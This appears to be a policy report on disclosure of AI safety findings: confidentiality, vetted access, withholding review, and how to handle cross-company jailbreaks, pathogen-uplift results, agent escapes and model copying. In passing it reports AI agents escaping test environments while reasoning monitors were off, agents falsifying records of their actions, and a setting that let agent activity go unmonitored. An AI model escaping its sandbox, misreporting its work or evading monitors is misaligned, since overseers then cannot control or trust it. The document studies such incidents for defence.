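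### What secrecy costs

The most basic objection to confidentiality is that outsiders cannot check what companies say. For example, they cannot check the Frontier Model Forum's claim that sharing has made its members' models safer. The best reply is that an independent assessor can check on the public's behalf. An evaluator from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found that changing one setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify activity by Anthropic's own agents, which would then probably go unmonitored.

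The public benefits from outside assessments of AI companies only if it hears the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing evaluators inside AI companies, describes four degrees of publicity: none, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A bare statement can mislead, because readers may assume that the company passed. A summary gives the conclusions and the limits on the evaluators' access, but not enough evidence for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. Readers can still rely on a summary if the assessor controls the text and marks any redaction that affects the conclusions, but not if an exit clause lets the company block the findings. The paper accepts such clauses as a possible way to persuade reluctant companies to take part.

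Secrecy also leaves out academics and smaller or foreign developers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay whose author admits parts of it are speculative, argues that outside researchers have to guess what the large companies are doing. They may repeat work a company has already finished, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is handling it. A small developer may release a model with a weakness that its larger competitors already know how to fix.

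Companies could reply that they can give vetted outsiders access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of information a company might give evaluators about its safeguards. At the lowest level, the company lists its safeguards and the types of incident it tracks. At the next, it adds figures on how accurately its filters work. At the highest, it shares the filters' thresholds, weights and training data, which would also help an attacker most if they leaked. A university group could do useful work with the middle level. A rival start-up is in a weaker position, because its competitors would decide whether to trust it. Vetted access therefore works better for researchers than for rival companies, which need a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center to choose who receives a warning.

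#### Embarrassment disguised as hazard

A company can call a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The evidence that this happens is anecdotal. The essay on closed-door research cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on such risks was published. The essay suggests that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

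One remedy is to make someone sign for each decision to withhold. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that includes an independent reviewer and, in most cases, an outside expert. It would have to record:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk enough
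- how much to disclose, and to whom
- when to reconsider

A public log would name the committee's members and the type of material withheld, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could ask for a second review by a partly new committee. This process suits a research paper that can wait a few weeks. After a break-in, a company has to warn people within hours, so it should send the warnings first and let the committee decide later what to publish.

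The procedure cannot help with a finding that a company never writes down. Fear of lawsuits is one reason for such omissions, so participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted liability protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* endorses limits on redaction that let a developer remove commercially sensitive material, but not findings that are simply unfavorable. These limits do not settle whether a developer may remove a report that a safeguard fails half the time, which is both commercially sensitive and unfavorable. The committee would make false claims of hazard riskier for the people who sign them, but it would not prevent them all.

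#### Collusion and theft

Competitors who meet to discuss hazards could also discuss prices or release dates. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but outsiders have to take that on trust. The claim would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the industry read a sample of the messages. That person would notice talk of release dates, but might not notice if several companies learned that their models had the same flaw and none told its customers. A deadline for public notice is the best protection against that.

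A collection of dangerous findings also attracts thieves. If six companies each hold a copy of the same jailbreak collection, it is only as secure as the most careless company keeps it. Companies can keep less, for example by deleting the dangerous answers and storing only the prompts that produced them. This mostly works for weapons instructions, which few recipients need, but it works less well for jailbreaks, because developers want to keep old ones for testing new models.

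A leaked collection would also spoil those tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that the more prompts are public, the harder it is to show that a model was not trained on them. A model could then score well because it had seen the prompts, but still fail against a new jailbreak.

### Between secrecy and publication

The holder of a finding can disclose separate parts of it, such as the fact that it exists, its seriousness, its cause and the method of attack, at different times or to different audiences. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

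| Form | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | That a problem exists now, and the details later | Old copies of a model may still be vulnerable when the details come out |
| Anonymized totals | How often something happens | Few companies contribute, so readers may guess whose incidents they were |
| The lesson without the method | What to change | Readers cannot test the claim themselves |
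| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers' conclusions | Someone has to choose the researchers, and any of them could leak |

Delayed disclosure needs an end date. If publication must wait until every affected company has made repairs, the slowest company can postpone it indefinitely. A fixed date prevents this, and an outsider such as the CERT Coordination Center could grant an extension when a repair is under way.

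Anonymized totals can still reveal a single company's number. Suppose six developers together report 12 escapes by their agents, and four have said publicly that they had none. Each of the other two can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. Kolt and colleagues would remove names from reports that go to other developers and outside experts, but let government agencies with good security see the names. Totals do not always have to be anonymous, though. A benchmark can publish how often jailbreaks succeed against each named product and show the exact prompts only to the affected companies and authorized reviewers.

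Defenders often need the general lesson of a finding more than its details. Participants in the risk-modeling workshop thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than the numbers in it. For example, in a model of weight theft, the thief might steal a contractor's password, use the account to reach a server and copy files unnoticed. Any developer can check its own defenses against those steps. The estimated chance that each step would succeed at one company is of little use to the others, and would show a thief where to start.

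### Four findings

The same questions apply to every finding, but the answers differ a great deal.

| Finding | Who can act, and how fast | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | The developers, within days; businesses that run open-weight copies, more slowly | A text that anyone can paste into a chatbot |
| Measured help with a pathogen | The developer, within days; health agencies, over months or years | The pathogen, the test tasks and the prompts that drew out the help |
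| An agent leaving its test environment | Everyone who tests agents, and the victims, within hours or days | An unrepaired flaw, and ways of fooling monitors |
| Accounts copying a model | The developer and its competitors, within days | The method of detection, and customers' identities |

#### A jailbreak across companies

The CERT center's handling of the two shared jailbreaks in 2025 is a good example to follow, because the developers heard first and the public got only a general description. A finder should likewise warn every company whose product fails the test, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, and set a date for publishing a notice that lists the affected products and the severity.

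A deadline puts pressure on slow companies but does not guarantee a repair. In May 2026, a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The notice should name a company that has done nothing, even though this helps attackers find a target. Attackers can try every major chatbot in an afternoon anyway, while customers and regulators have no easy way to find out which ones are still vulnerable.

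Whether to publish the wording of a jailbreak depends on what it makes a model do. If it produces help with weapons, only vetted researchers should get it, even after online services are fixed, because old copies of open-weight models would still respond to it. If it only makes a chatbot swear, the finder can post it right away.

#### Measured help with a pathogen

Suppose a developer asks 60 people without biological training to plan a dangerous experiment. Half use the developer's model and half use only a search engine. Twelve people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with four in the second. The difference matters most because it shows what the model adds to publicly available information.

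Under the division Kolt and colleagues proposed, other developers and independent experts would see this result, but only government would receive the list of biological data used in training and the methods for improving the model's biological skills. The developer could share the most dangerous details with only a few agencies. Other developers could then run a similar test on their own models without learning how to make a model better at biology.

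The public cannot do much about a particular pathogen, but people have reason to know that a company sells a model with this ability. The developer can publish the numbers, its safeguards and the name of an outside tester, and leave out the pathogen, the task and the prompts. A real drawback is that the numbers might attract someone with bad intentions, though such a person would probably try the most capable models anyway.

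If the developer plans to release the model's weights, the timing of disclosure matters more than the wording. Agencies need the result before the release, while the developer can still cancel it. Once people have downloaded the model, a public statement that it helps with pathogens draws attention to a model that nobody can withdraw, so agencies should have time to prepare before the developer makes one. A restriction on the details could last for years, so whoever imposes it should check every year whether textbooks or other models now contain the same information.

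#### An agent leaving its test environment

This is the strongest case for publication because so many organizations can use the lesson. The developer should immediately and privately warn the victim and the maker of any vulnerable software, then publish the cause within weeks.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped through a weakness in a tool that fetches software packages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running during those tests. In similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, the companies had set up the test environments wrongly, so their models could reach the internet. Another developer could check its own tests for these faults in a day or two. Once the package tool is repaired, an attacker would learn little from a published account.

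Publication carries one risk that has no close equivalent in ordinary software, because AI models learn from public text. METR and Redwood Research found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed contained falsified records of what the agents had done. A detailed description of the method could teach it to later models. The essay on closed-door research mentions a related worry, that models trained on stories of misbehaving AI may be more likely to misbehave, but its author was unsure whether this outweighed the benefits of publication. Developers can also keep such descriptions out of their training data, which has far fewer drawbacks than hiding them from everyone. The public account should therefore include the fact that the agents falsified records and how often, while the exact commands should go only to other developers and to investigators.

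Failed attempts can stay in the periodic totals unless they exposed a new weakness. Companies may want to omit such cases from a public summary because they did no harm, so an outside assessor should decide which ones to include.

#### Accounts copying a model

Suppose a group uses 400 accounts to copy a developer's model by collecting its answers. Each account asks about 5,000 questions a month, which is not unusual for a business customer, but all of them work through the same topics in the same order. If the developer published that pattern, the group would shuffle its questions to avoid detection. It makes sense to share the pattern only with competitors that could look for it in their own records.

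But secrecy is unfair to innocent customers. A university running a large safety test may look much like someone copying a model, and it would not know that several companies had received a description of its behavior. Antitrust law already gives companies a reason to decide separately whether to close an account, and they should also let the customer appeal.

Secrecy about the scale of copying is harder to justify. Companies cite the problem when they ask officials for help, so they should publish the number of accounts and questions involved and the share of questions about hacking or biology. These totals would tell copiers little they didn't already know. A vetted researcher could check them against a sample of the questions, with customers' details removed. If few of the questions were about either subject, the companies would have a commercial dispute, which they could pursue through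 contracts and the courts without a safety channel.
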